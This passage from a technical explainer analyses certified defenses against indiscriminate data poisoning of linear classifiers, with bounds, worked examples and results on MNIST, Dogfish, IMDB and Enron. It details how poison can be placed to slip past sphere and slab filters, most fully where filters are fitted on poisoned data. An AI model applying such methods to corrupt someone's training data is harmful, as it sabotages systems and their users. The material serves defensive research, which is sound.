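The clean data push the first weight up until every clean point has a margin above 1. Each stored point at the upper corner tilts θ slightly upward, so the lower corner is the worst point in the next round. The candidate attack therefore consists of three points at each corner.

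The best bound is U\* = 0.03. Suppose the defender trains on the clean data and these six points. If the second weight is b, each upper point has a loss of at least 1 − √5b and each lower point has a loss of at least 1 + √5b, so the six together have a loss of at least 6 whatever weights the learner chooses. Dividing by 200 gives 0.03. The attack therefore attains the bound, so M = 0.03 and no further search could improve either the bound or the attack.

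### Why the bound and the attack approach each other

Proposition 1 in the 2017 paper makes this relation general. Let A be the smallest training loss, divided by n, that a learner can reach on the clean data plus the candidate attack. Then

A ≤ M ≤ U\*, and U\* − A ≤ Regret/(εn).

The upper half, M ≤ U\*, holds because U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ. The lower half holds because M is the maximum over all permitted sets of poison and the candidate attack is one of those sets, so the training loss it forces cannot be higher than M, even if it isn't the best attack. When Steinhardt and colleagues submitted the paper to NIPS, one reviewer objected that the algorithm produces only intermediate points on the way to an optimum, so there was no reason for those points to give a lower bound on M. The reviewer withdrew the objection after their response.

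Regret is a term from online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function in each round and must choose θ before seeing it. The regret is the total loss the learner suffers, minus the total loss of the best single θ chosen with hindsight. Here the loss function in round t is

f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t),

where (x_t, y_t) is the point stored in that round and θ_t is the weight vector that the algorithm holds at the start of it.

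The stored point in round t is the worst permitted point for θ_t, so f_t(θ_t) equals U(θ_t), which is at least U\*. The learner's average loss is therefore at least U\*. The best fixed θ in hindsight minimizes the average of f_t(θ) over all εn rounds. That average is the total loss on the clean data and all the stored points, divided by n, which is the training loss of θ on the clean data and the candidate attack. Its minimum is A, so the average regret is at least U\* − A.

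It remains to show that the average regret becomes small, and this is where convexity comes in. Steinhardt and colleagues use a slightly different update and state a regret bound for it without proof, but the argument for plain gradient descent is short. Let G be the greatest length that any gradient can have, T = εn the number of rounds, and θ′ any allowed weight vector. For a convex loss, a step of size η changes the squared distance to θ′ as follows:

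‖θ_{t+1} − θ′‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ′‖² − 2η(f_t(θ_t) − f_t(θ′)) + η²G².

So whenever the algorithm does much worse than θ′, it moves towards θ′. It starts at zero, at most ρ from θ′, so it can't keep doing much worse for long. Adding up the inequality over all rounds gives a regret of at most ρ²/(2η) + ηTG²/2. A step size of ρ/(G√T) minimizes this bound and gives an average regret of at most ρG/√T. Kakade and colleagues give a regret bound for online linear prediction that falls at the same rate.

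This guarantee is weak at low poisoned fractions because the number of rounds equals the number of poison points. At ε = 0.03, there are 54 rounds on Dogfish and 390 on MNIST-1-7, so 1/√T, which is then multiplied by ρG, is 0.14 and 0.05 respectively. The defender doesn't need to rely on the guarantee, though, because training an SVM on the candidate attack gives A directly, and M can differ from either A or U\* by at most U\* − A.

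In the six-round run, the average regret is 0.30, almost all of it from the first three rounds, when the weights were still far from their final values. Proposition 1 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.30, while the true gap is zero. The reviewer who doubted the lower bound also asked why points from the earliest rounds should make a good attack. In general they may not, and the version of the algorithm in Koh and colleagues runs preliminary rounds before storing any points. If the example ran three such rounds and then stored six points, the average regret would fall to about 0.0002.

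### Where the bound overstates the harm

In the worked example the bound equals M, but the attack does no damage. The attacker can place all the poison at the origin, which passes both filters with either label. An input of zero has a score of zero whatever the weights, so each poison point has a loss of exactly 1 and the training loss cannot fall below 0.03. Since this added loss is the same for all weights, it does not change which weights minimize the training loss. The learner still chooses weights such as (0.5, 0), for which the clean loss is zero.

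With both filters in place, every permitted positive point has a first coordinate of at least 0, and every permitted negative point has a first coordinate of at most 0. Raising the first weight therefore never increases the loss on a poison point, and it reduces the clean loss until the weight reaches 0.5. A learner with no penalty or tight limit on its weights will raise it at least that far, so the worst clean loss any attack can cause here is zero, while the certificate is 0.03.

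Dropping the slab raises M to 0.045, which the attacker achieves with positive points at (−1, 0) and negative points at (1, 0). These points push the first weight down with a strength of only 0.03, while the clean data push it up with a strength of 2. The clean loss is again zero, so in this example the slab lowers the certificate by a third without preventing any harm.

The bound is loose because it includes the loss on the poison itself, which doesn't matter after training. Koh and colleagues explain that this loss tends to be large when ε is small. If no model can fit both the clean data and the poison, training minimizes the combined loss by fitting the clean data and leaving a high loss on a few poison points. The combined loss may then be high while the test loss stays low. The candidate attack has the same weakness because it aims for a high combined loss, so the 2018 paper modifies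 it to produce points that the learner can fit.

The count is exact when the poison has no loss under the final weights, as in the earlier one-feature example with a single poison point at 200 and no filter. The trained weight in that example is −0.005, so the poison point has a margin of exactly 1 and zero loss. All of the training loss comes from the clean points, at 1.005 each. Attackers do the most damage with points that pull the model away from the clean data and that the model then fits well.

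The hinge loss can also rise without any change in the error rate. If the weights in the two-dimensional example shrank from (0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0), the clean loss would rise from 0 to 0.5, but the classifier would still get every clean point right. A low certificate is therefore good evidence that a dataset is hard to poison, as long as the approximations hold, but only an attack that raises the test error would show that a dataset with a high certificate is vulnerable.

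### What a defender needs in order to use it

The method depends on convexity to be practical. For a neural network, U(θ) would still be an upper bound on M, since that proof doesn't require convexity. But training might stop well short of the minimum, while M is defined for a learner that reaches it. Finding the worst permitted input would also become a hard problem, so the defender might underestimate U(θ). Finally, the lowest value of U could be far above M, because the regret argument would no longer guarantee a small gap. A reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues raised this last point, asking whether the method would still be informative for non-convex losses.

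The method applies to a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a fixed neural network, as with Dogfish. The calculation allows the attacker to choose any feature vector that passes the filters, even if no photograph would produce it. This only enlarges F, so the certificate remains valid but may be too pessimistic. The same applies to text if the defender lets word counts take fractional values during the calculation. However, the attacker must round the candidate attack's points to whole word counts before submitting them, and the rounded points may not pass the filters.

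A certificate also applies only to the classifier, loss function, regularization and filter used to compute it. If the defender changes the features or the penalty strength, M changes and the defender has to recalculate it. One NIPS reviewer considered this sensitivity check the main value of the method, since a defender who finds a high bound can try a different filter or model.

The most restrictive requirement is clean data, because both the clean loss in U(θ) and the centroids of a fixed filter come from points that the defender knows are free of poison. A company that has already mixed its records with submissions from strangers can't be sure that a certificate computed from the mixture is correct. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore see the method as a tool for the design stage. A company that plans to train on public submissions could first collect a trusted sample, compute the bound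 for several filters and poisoned fractions, and decide whether the worst case is acceptable before it accepts any submissions.

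## What the bounds showed on image and text data

Steinhardt and colleagues ran this kind of design-stage check on all four datasets, computing a bound and a candidate attack for each. Their defender applied the sphere and slab filters together, using true class centroids that the poison could not move. Nobody can deploy such an oracle filter, but it is a useful test because defenders who have to estimate the centroids from poisoned data should worry about any attack that beats it.

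### The image datasets

On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, the researchers raised ε to 0.3, which added 3,902 poison images to MNIST-1-7 and 540 to Dogfish. The certified loss stayed below 0.1 throughout, compared with a hinge loss without poison of 0.03 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.05 on Dogfish. The certificates limit test error to 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, and the highest test error any attack reached was 4%.

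Since U(θ) includes ε times the worst permitted loss, a certified bound of 0.07 at ε = 0.3 limits that loss to 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23. The corresponding limit for Dogfish is 0.33. A hinge loss below 1 means a correct prediction, so in each case some linear classifier fits the clean data well and also agrees with the attacker's label on every point the filters permit.

This fits Steinhardt and colleagues' observation that, except at small ε, the trained SVM fitted the poison almost perfectly while losing little accuracy on the clean images. Nearly all the training loss therefore came from clean points, so the bound was close to the actual clean loss. The bound is looser when the poison keeps a high loss.

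The researchers compared the candidate attack with two simpler ones. The first, following Biggio and colleagues, moved the poison points by gradient descent on the test loss. The second added copies of clean points with their labels flipped, if the flipped copies passed the filters. The candidate attack did the most damage in every comparison. Gradient descent seemed to get stuck in local optima, and label flipping was too weak, partly because the filters limit which points can be flipped. If one classifier gets every permitted point right, the permitted regions for the two labels cannot overlap. A clean point that passes the filters under its own label will then fail them under the other, so the attacker can flip only clean outliers. A defender who tested only these two baselines would have underestimated the possible loss.

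The candidate attack could place its points anywhere in the permitted region. On MNIST-1-7, all of them were in the negative class, and most were close to a single location on the region's edge.

The Dogfish certificate deserves more caution than the one for MNIST-1-7 because it uses training loss in place of test loss on a dataset with more features than training images. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues attacked Dogfish with no filter in place and let the attacker see the test set. With 3% poison, test error rose to 31.8%, but error on the clean training images was only 6.5%. A limit on training loss can miss this kind of damage. The 2017 gradient baseline also targeted test loss and stayed within 4%. That is mildly reassuring, but a method that gets stuck is weak evidence that no better attack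 exists.

### The text datasets

On IMDB, 750 poison reviews (ε = 0.03) raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though they had to pass the oracle filter. The increase of 11 percentage points is almost four times the poisoned fraction. Enron was also much easier to attack than the image datasets. Label flipping failed again, and the gradient baseline does not apply to word counts, which cannot change in small steps.

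The IMDB attack succeeded despite the filter, but this did not contradict the certificate, because the computed bound was much higher than the loss the attack caused. On the image datasets, the candidate attack reached the bound on training loss, as expected from Proposition 1. On both text datasets, it fell well short of the bound because word counts must be whole numbers.

To compute the bound, Steinhardt and colleagues dropped that requirement and let a document contain fractions of a word. The bound remains valid, but it may include loss from documents that nobody could write. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 10,000 rare words have an average count of almost zero in both classes, and that the classifier treats each as equally strong evidence for a negative label. The attacker wants a positive-labelled document with the lowest possible score. The sphere has a radius of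 10, so the document's squared distance from its centre can be at most 100.

- With fractional counts, the attacker can include 0.1 of every word. The squared distance is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and the counts add up to 1,000.
- With whole counts, each new word adds 1 to the squared distance. The attacker can include only 100 words, so the counts add up to 100.

The fractional document lowers the score ten times as far as any real document made from these words. Simple random rounding doesn't make the attack feasible, because turning each 0.1 into a 1 with probability one tenth gives a document of about 1,000 words at a distance of about 32, far outside the sphere.

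The other part of the gap comes from the attack, which may be weaker than the best one available. The function U(θ) is convex in θ even when the permitted points are discrete, so a solver that always found the worst whole-number document would restore the guarantee of Proposition 1. But integer quadratic programs can take a great deal of computation to solve. For Enron, the researchers used the commercial solver Gurobi to find approximate solutions. IMDB was too large even for that, so they solved the fractional problem and rounded the result at random. The worst-case loss for text lies between the loss the attack caused and the upper bound, and the 2018 paper raised the lower of these two values with better attacks and rounding.

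### From a conjecture about dimension to measurable quantities

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference between IMDB and MNIST-1-7 to IMDB's many irrelevant words. This explanation matches the geometry of the sphere in high dimensions, but in 2017 the evidence for it was a comparison of a few datasets that also differ in many other ways.

Suya and colleagues turned a similar idea into three measurable quantities. Let w be the weights of a linear classifier and C the set of points that the attacker may submit. C corresponds to the feasible set F, but in most of their experiments it reflects only natural limits, such as the range of pixel values, with no filter.

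- Projected separability, Sep, is the distance between the average scores ⟨w, x⟩ of the two classes.
- Projected standard deviation, SD, measures how much the scores vary within a class. It is the square root of the two within-class variances, averaged in proportion to class size.
- Projected constraint size, Size, is the highest score of any point in C minus the lowest.

Doubling the weights would double Sep, SD and Size without changing any prediction, so the researchers compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. They expect a dataset to resist poisoning when both ratios are high.

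The 10,000-feature Gaussian example shows what the second ratio, Sep/Size, adds. Suppose the classifier has a weight of 0.5 along the line between the centroids and weights of total length 0.3 at right angles to it. With both filters in place, Sep/SD is 3.4 whether there are two features or 10,000, but Size grows from about 5 to about 65, so Sep/Size falls from 0.37 to 0.03. The extra features leave the clean classes as distinct as before but give the attacker far more room to place poisoned points.

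The theory behind the ratios has two parts. The first is an upper limit on the error after the best possible attack. For the hinge loss, it is

error ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + Size),

where both the clean loss and Size refer to the classifier trained on clean data. This is U(θ) evaluated at the clean weights, with a cruder estimate of the worst permitted loss. As long as the decision boundary passes through C, no permitted point can have a score farther than Size on the wrong side. Sep and SD do not appear in the formula. They matter indirectly, since classes that lie far apart relative to their spread tend to have a low clean loss.

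The limit is loose. In the two-dimensional example with both filters and weights (0.5, 0), Size is 4 and the formula gives 0.15, while U(θ) is 0.03. Suya and colleagues also searched for the weights that minimize the bound, as in the 2017 method. With 3% poison and no filter, they obtained limits of 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The 2017 oracle filters had given limits of 7% and 10% with ten times as much poison, though the two papers' training settings may also differ.

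The second part is an exact solution for a toy problem with one feature, two equally common Gaussian classes, and a weight of either +1 or −1. The best attack places mislabeled points at one or both ends of the permitted interval. If the attacker has enough poison and the interval is wide enough, the weight changes sign and the classifier gets most points wrong. Otherwise the attack can only move the boundary. Moving it by one standard deviation raises the error from 0.1% to 1.1% when the class averages are six standard deviations apart, but from 15.9% to 26.1% when they are two apart. Greater separation also makes it harder to move the boundary or flip the weight's sign.

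### How well the ratios track vulnerability

Suya and colleagues measured the ratios on seven datasets and compared them with the damage from the best of four published attacks at ε = 0.03, with no filters in place. Adult is a census dataset, and Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails nearest the clean decision boundary. They added IMDB in an appendix and took its error increase from Koh and colleagues, whose attacks had to pass filters. The figures below are for an SVM.

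| Dataset | Clean error | Increase under attack (percentage points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST-6-9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

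Both ratios separate the datasets that resist attack from those where attacks raise error sharply. Clean error does not separate them, since Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error in the table and the largest increase under attack. The ratios rank individual datasets less reliably. Among the three most resistant datasets, the one with the smallest increase has the lowest ratios. Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST-4-9, but its error increases slightly more. The Dogfish figure is also uncertain, because Suya and colleagues counted training as well as test images to offset the overfitting described above.

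Adult fits the pattern partly because the table counts only test points that the clean classifier gets right. Over all test points, Adult's Sep/SD drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although attacks barely affect Adult. Suya and colleagues argue for counting only these points because the increase in error depends on points that were classified correctly before the attack. That is reasonable, but a single dataset with a high clean error is a weak test of the rule. Sep/Size is less sensitive to the choice, and Adult's value of 0.18 over all points is still near those of the digit pairs.

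The researchers acknowledge that correlations across eight datasets cannot show that the ratios cause the differences, so they altered MNIST-1-7 directly. In one experiment, they let the attacker use pixel values up to a limit c instead of 1. This changes Size but not the clean data, so Sep/SD stays the same. The increase in error was 2.4 percentage points at c = 1, 7.8 at c = 5 and 15.6 at c = 10. Images with pixel values above 1 would be invalid in practice, but the experiment is good evidence that giving the attacker more room makes an otherwise identical dataset easier to poison.

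The other experiment replaced images far from the decision boundary with copies of images near it. At the most extreme setting, Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the increase in error rose to 8.1 percentage points. Sep/Size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so the larger increase can't be attributed to the change in Sep/SD alone. The first experiment offers a partial check, because at c = 2 Sep/Size was also 0.12 but the increase was only 3.6 points. The remaining 4.5 points probably come from the weaker separation or some other effect of the duplicated images.

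The ratios may also explain why sphere and slab filters help some datasets more than others. Suya and colleagues compared attacks with and without the two filters.

| Dataset and poisoned fraction | Increase without filters | Increase with filters | Sep/Size without filters | Sep/Size with filters | Sep/SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, ε = 0.10 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 6.25 |
| Dogfish, ε = 0.03 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 5.14 |
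| Enron, ε = 0.03 | 31.9 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.18 |

Filtering raises Sep/Size on every dataset and leaves Sep/SD unchanged. On Enron, Sep/Size improves roughly tenfold, to almost the same value as on filtered Dogfish, yet the attack still does about six times as much damage on Enron as on Dogfish. Restricting where an attacker can place points does little to protect a dataset whose classes lie close together along the classifier's direction. For such a dataset, a defender may gain more from better features than from a stricter cutoff.

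Suya and colleagues tested that idea by training linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from a series of neural networks. Better networks gave higher ratios and smaller increases in error, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error. When they excluded trucks and ships from the networks' training data, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. The ratios did not predict the damage in a comparison between different kinds of neural network. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had higher ratios than a simple network trained on MNIST, but published attacks damaged it more.

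### What later work adds

Several later results bear on parts of this explanation, though they involve other attackers or learners. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), which is relevant to how much freedom the attacker has, reports attacks on a linear classifier that uses features from a fixed network. The attacks became much weaker when the poison images had to look harmless, lowering accuracy by only 2.5% and 4.4% in the reported settings.

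*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) proves that a linear learner can tolerate a constant share of corrupted examples if the clean classes have a large margin and the data satisfy certain distributional conditions. When only one of these conditions held, the share that the best earlier methods could tolerate depended on the margin or the desired accuracy. The result supports the idea that well-separated data are easier to protect, but the paper's learner reweights its training points to limit the influence of corrupted ones, which an ordinary SVM does not do.

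The conjecture about dimension has gained some theoretical support. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studies linear and logistic regression with D features, H honest points and P poison points. The learner limits each point's influence by clipping its gradient or by taking a geometric median of all the gradients. If honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the honest sample is very large, and D is at least 169H²/P², the attacker can make training stall at any model they choose. This is because each honest point in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the direction the learner needs, whereas the attacker can line up all the poison. At ε = 0.03 the condition on D requires about 188,000 features, twice as many as IMDB has, so the theorem does not itself explain the IMDB result. In Hoang's experiments on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images,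 using fewer features gave the attacker less to exploit but also limited what the model could learn.

More recent work qualifies the conjecture by showing that the ratio of features to data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse a regression model with heavy-tailed data, which they built to explain how poison degrades language models. Their learner caps the influence of extreme points, and the best cap depends on ε. For one choice of tail, dividing the poisoned fraction by ten divides the damage by about 32 when data are plentiful relative to features, but only by about 5 when the two grow in proportion. The model uses ridge regression and shifted labels instead of an SVM and a distance filter, so these rates do not carry over to the four datasets.

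The closest 2025 work to this question, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), estimates how many training labels an attacker must change to alter the prediction for one chosen test point. It proves that finding the exact number is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The attacker in this work cannot add points or choose features, so the results neither confirm nor refute an account based on the size of the permitted region.

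The ratio of features to training points only partly explains why some of the four datasets were more vulnerable than others. It is lowest for MNIST-1-7 and highest for IMDB, which fits IMDB's greater vulnerability. But Dogfish and Enron have almost the same ratio, and without filters the same amount of poison raised the error about four times as much on Enron. Their class separation differs by a similar factor, with a Sep/SD of 5.14 for Dogfish and 1.18 for Enron.

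## When the filter is fitted on poisoned data

The low error on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish depended on an oracle filter. When the defender has to estimate the centroids from the training data, each poison point affects the filter as well as the classifier. It moves the centroid of its labelled class, which changes the points the filter deletes. Steinhardt and colleagues call such filters data-dependent and analyse them separately from fixed ones.

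### How far the sphere moves

Suppose the two classes have n/2 clean points each, and the attacker puts all εn poison points at one location x with a positive label. Poison then makes up a share w = 2ε/(1 + 2ε) of the positive class, and the estimated centroid is

μ̂₊ = μ₊ + w(x − μ₊).

The centroid has moved a fraction w of the way towards the poison, so the distance from the poison to the new centroid is only (1 − w)‖x − μ₊‖. With a fixed radius r, the poison passes the sphere filter if

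‖x − μ₊‖ ≤ r/(1 − w) = (1 + 2ε)r.

The last column of the table applies this to the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 features, where the sphere deletes 5% of the clean points if there is no poison.

| ε | Poison as a share of its class | Farthest permitted poison | Shift of the centroid | Clean points of that class deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.7% | 1.06r | 0.06r | 8% |
| 0.05 | 9.1% | 1.10r | 0.10r | 18% |
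| 0.3 | 37.5% | 1.6r | 0.6r | nearly all |

The attacker gains little at ε = 0.03, but at ε = 0.3 can place poison much farther out. The loss of clean data may do even more harm. In 10,000 dimensions nearly all the clean points lie close to the edge of the sphere, so moving the centre by 0.6r leaves them outside. The classifier would then learn the positive class from the poison alone. This would violate the certificate's assumption that the defender keeps all the important clean points.

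A defender can avoid this collapse by recomputing the radius so that the filter always deletes 5% of each class. But the radius then grows as the centroid moves away from the clean points. At ε = 0.3, poison at a distance of about 200 from the clean centroid would be no farther from the shifted centroid than a typical clean point, so it would pass the sphere filter at twice the usual distance. Once half the class is poison, there is no limit on how far away the poison can be.

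### How the slab turns

The data-dependent slab replaces both true centroids with estimates:

|⟨x − μ̂_y, μ̂_y − μ̂_−y⟩| ≤ s_y.

Moving one centroid changes the point from which the filter measures displacement, as well as the direction and length of the line between the centroids. The two-dimensional example shows all three effects, with clean centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), r = 3, and s = 8. The table gives two places where an attacker could put all the poison, labeled positive, at ε = 0.3.

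| Poison location | Distance from clean centroid | Slab score with clean centroids | Estimated positive centroid | Distance from estimate | Slab score with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.8, 0) | 4.8 | 19.2 | (0.2, 0) | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| (−2, 2.5) | 4.7 | 16.0 | (0.5, 0.94) | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The oracle filters would delete both points, but the data-dependent filters keep them. The first point passes with a positive label even though it lies beyond the negative centroid. The missing scale factor in the slab score helps it pass. The estimated centroids are 2.2 apart instead of 4, so the same threshold allows a longer movement along the line.

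The second point pulls the positive centroid up as well as left, which turns the line between the centroids by about 21 degrees. Relative to the new centroid, the point is 2.5 to the left and 1.56 up, and these displacements partly cancel in the slab score. If the defender corrected the scale problem by fixing the slab's half-width at 2, the first point would fail because it is 3 from the new centroid along the line. The second would still pass because its displacement along the turned line is only 1.8.

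If all the clean points sit at their centroids, poison at (−2.8, 0) forces a training loss of 0.72. With oracle filters, M is 0.3 at the same ε. The clean loss is still zero in this small example, because the clean points pull the first weight up with strength 2 and the poison pulls it down with strength only 0.84.

Estimating the centroids from poisoned data can help the slab catch some attacks. In the 10,000-feature example at ε = 0.03, an attacker could put all the poison in the positive class, 100 units from the centroid in one perpendicular direction. These points score zero under the oracle slab but about 534 under the data-dependent slab, which deletes them, because the poison shifts the positive centroid and tilts the line between the centroids towards the poison. The attacker can avoid this by labelling half of the poison negative and placing it at the same distance and in the same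 direction from the negative centroid. Both centroids then shift in parallel, so the line keeps its direction and the score returns to zero.

### A bound when the attacker can move the filter

Against a fixed filter, the worst attack on a given θ puts every poison point at the same location. With a data-dependent filter, each poison point affects whether the others pass, so the attacker has to choose all of them together. Steinhardt and colleagues simplify this problem by letting the attacker choose a probability distribution π over labelled points instead of a list of εn points. Write F(π) for the feasible set that results when the poison follows π. The new bound is

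Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε × max over π of E_π[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where the maximum covers only distributions that place all their weight inside F(π). Any actual set of poison points corresponds to a distribution with equal weight on each point. Allowing other distributions can only help the attacker, so Ũ(θ) is still an upper bound on M for every θ.

Fitting the filter on poisoned data makes it harder to obtain an attack along with the bound. In the two-dimensional example at ε = 0.3, positive poison passes both filters if it is all at (−2.8, 0) or all at (4, 0). If the attacker puts half at each location, the centroid moves only to (1.475, 0), and the sphere deletes the points at (−2.8, 0) because they are 4.3 away from it. The average of two permitted distributions may therefore not be permitted, so the set of permitted distributions is not convex.

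Algorithm 1 builds its attack by pooling the worst points from all its rounds. A data-dependent filter may reject the pooled set even if it would have accepted each round's poison separately. Proposition 1 therefore no longer applies, and the bound and the attack's loss are not guaranteed to approach each other. The researchers instead draw εn points from each round's distribution as a candidate attack and keep the most damaging one. Any attack that passes the filter still gives a valid lower bound on M, but a large gap between the lower and upper bounds may remain however long the algorithm runs.

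### From thousands of features to a small matrix

Finding the worst distribution is difficult in general, but the hinge loss makes it manageable for the sphere and slab. For a fixed θ, the poison points with a positive label fall into two groups, those with positive loss and those with zero loss. The loss is linear across the first group, so replacing those points with their weighted average doesn't change the expected loss. The estimated centroid also stays the same, and the permitted region is convex for given centroids, so the average still passes the filter. The same replacement works for the points with zero loss. Doing this for both labels leaves poison at no more than four locations.

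Poisoned points with no loss can still help the attacker by moving the centroids. An attacker might use part of the poison on harmless-looking points that shift the filter far enough for the damaging points to pass.

Let x_a,y and x_b,y be the two poison locations with label y, let π_a,y and π_b,y be their weights, and let p_y be the share of clean points with that label. The estimated centroid is

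μ̂_y = (p_y μ_y + ε π_a,y x_a,y + ε π_b,y x_b,y) / (p_y + ε π_a,y + ε π_b,y).

Steinhardt and colleagues print this formula without ε, which has to multiply the weights if the four of them add up to 1.

With the weights fixed, both filters and the loss depend only on the inner products among seven vectors: the four poison locations, the two clean centroids and θ. The attacker can therefore search over 7 × 7 matrices of inner products for the one with the highest loss. The entries must satisfy linear constraints, and the matrix must be positive semidefinite, which ensures that real vectors with those inner products exist. This is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves efficiently. The matrix is the same size for 784 pixels as for 2,048 neural-network features, and the attacker can recover actual poison points from the solution.

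The remaining unknowns are the four weights, which have three degrees of freedom because they add up to 1. The algorithm samples the weights at random many times, solves the semidefinite program for each sample, and keeps the highest loss.

This random search weakens the claim that the computed value is an upper bound. Ũ(θ) is defined by a maximum, which a search over samples can underestimate but not exceed. An underestimate may fall below M. The fixed-filter calculation doesn't have this problem, because its quadratic program finds the worst point exactly, up to numerical precision.

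The error is probably small if the search is dense. A grid that changes the weights in steps of 0.05 has only 1,771 combinations, so a defender could cover the space fairly thoroughly. But a proof would also require a bound on how much the loss could rise between neighbouring samples. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of data-dependent filters lacks rigorous guarantees, but say it often works well in practice.

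### Results on the image datasets

The researchers ran this method on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, using the sphere and slab filters together. At ε = 0.3, the attack did far more damage than any attack they had found against the oracle filters.

| Dataset | Test error without poison | Test error at ε = 0.3 | Hinge loss without poison | Hinge loss at ε = 0.3 | Certified error with oracle filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
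| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 7% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 22% | 0.05 | 0.59 | 10% |

An error of 40% is close to random guessing and well above the oracle certificate of 7%. This is consistent with the certificate, which covers only attacks on a filter that the poison cannot change. A defender who deploys a filter with estimated centroids therefore does not have that guarantee.

The MNIST-1-7 attack placed almost all its poison at one location. As in the two-dimensional example, the poison shifted the centroid of its class, which rotated the slab, and the poison ended up far beyond the opposite class's centroid. The sphere filter alone did not prevent this.

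Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. The poison amounts to 30% of the clean data, which few outsiders could supply. The semidefinite program also cannot limit individual pixels, so its solutions may not be valid images. A defender who rejected pixel values outside 0 to 1 might have done better than the one in the experiment.

MNIST-1-7 stayed safe for ε up to 0.05, with a maximum training loss of 0.12. If 0.12 is a true upper bound, it limits test error to about 12%. The oracle filters gave stronger protection, keeping the bound below 0.1 against six times as much poison. Steinhardt and colleagues say they could also certify Dogfish at these low fractions. They did not repeat the analysis on Enron or IMDB, where the semidefinite program could not restrict word counts to whole numbers.

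Koh and colleagues also fit their filters on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. They consider at most 3% poison and expect a few added points to have little effect on a centroid filter. The 1.06r in the first table supports this for the sphere, although they still have to allow for small movements of the filter when they choose the poison.

### Fitting the filter on trusted data

Estimating the centroids from a separate set of examples known to be clean makes the filter fixed again. Wang and colleagues analysed this arrangement for online learning. Their attacker can insert up to K examples anywhere in the data stream and tries to bring the final weights close to a target θ\*, such as the reverse of the correct classifier.

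For logistic regression, an example (x, y) changes the weights by

η yx / (1 + exp(y⟨θ, x⟩)),

where η is the learning rate. This is always a positive multiple of yx, so the final weights equal the starting weights plus a positive combination of the vectors yx that passed the filter. The attacker cannot reach a target if every permitted yx points away from it.

For the slab, let β = μ₊ − μ₋, and suppose the threshold s is at most the smaller of ⟨β, μ₊⟩ and −⟨β, μ₋⟩. Every permitted example then satisfies y⟨β, x⟩ ≥ 0, so no update can reduce ⟨β, θ⟩. If the learner starts from zero, ⟨β, θ⟩ can't become negative, however many points the attack uses. In the two-dimensional example both of these values are 8, so the slab with s = 8 rules out the reversed classifier. The same argument covers a regularized SVM without a bias term, because its weights are also a positive combination of the vectors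 yx.

A filter on distance to the centroid can give a similar guarantee, but only if its radius is no larger than the distance by which each centroid lies on the side that opposes the attacker's target. That distance is 2 for the reversed classifier in the two-dimensional example, and a radius of 2 would be far too small with 10,000 features.

At the other extreme, a simple attack works when the permitted region has the origin in its interior. Each poisoned point lies in the direction of the remaining gap, θ\* − θ, and closes at least a fixed fraction of it. If the fraction is a tenth, 22 points reduce the gap to a tenth of its original size and 44 reduce it to a hundredth.

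Between these extremes, the outcome depends on which distances the filter permits. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the model has one weight, and the attacker wants to move it from 0.5 to 1. If the attacker may use any positive-labelled point up to 10, a single point at about 1.63 is enough. If only the point at 10 is available, the attacker needs at least 8 copies of it, and if only the point at 20 is available, at least 551 copies. The classifier already gets these distant points right by a wide margin, so each one barely changes the weight.

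These conditions protect against particular targets but do not limit the error rate. In the two-dimensional example, the weights (0.01, 5) satisfy ⟨β, θ⟩ > 0, so the slab's guarantee does not exclude them. A classifier with those weights would rely almost entirely on the second feature and get nearly half the Gaussian points wrong. The slab condition also requires the origin to lie between the two centroids along their line. The researchers centred their data by subtracting the overall mean, which helps meet this requirement. Raw pixel values or word counts may not meet it at any threshold.

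The experiments used breast-cancer records, film reviews, handwritten digits, and photographs of bags and sandals. The attacker added 100 examples to each image stream (1.25% of the clean stream) and 200 to the reviews (2%). The slab defense remained effective at looser thresholds, except on the film reviews. An attack that Koh and colleagues had designed for batch training was mostly ineffective because it ignored the order in which the learner saw the examples. An attack's success against one kind of training is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed against the other.

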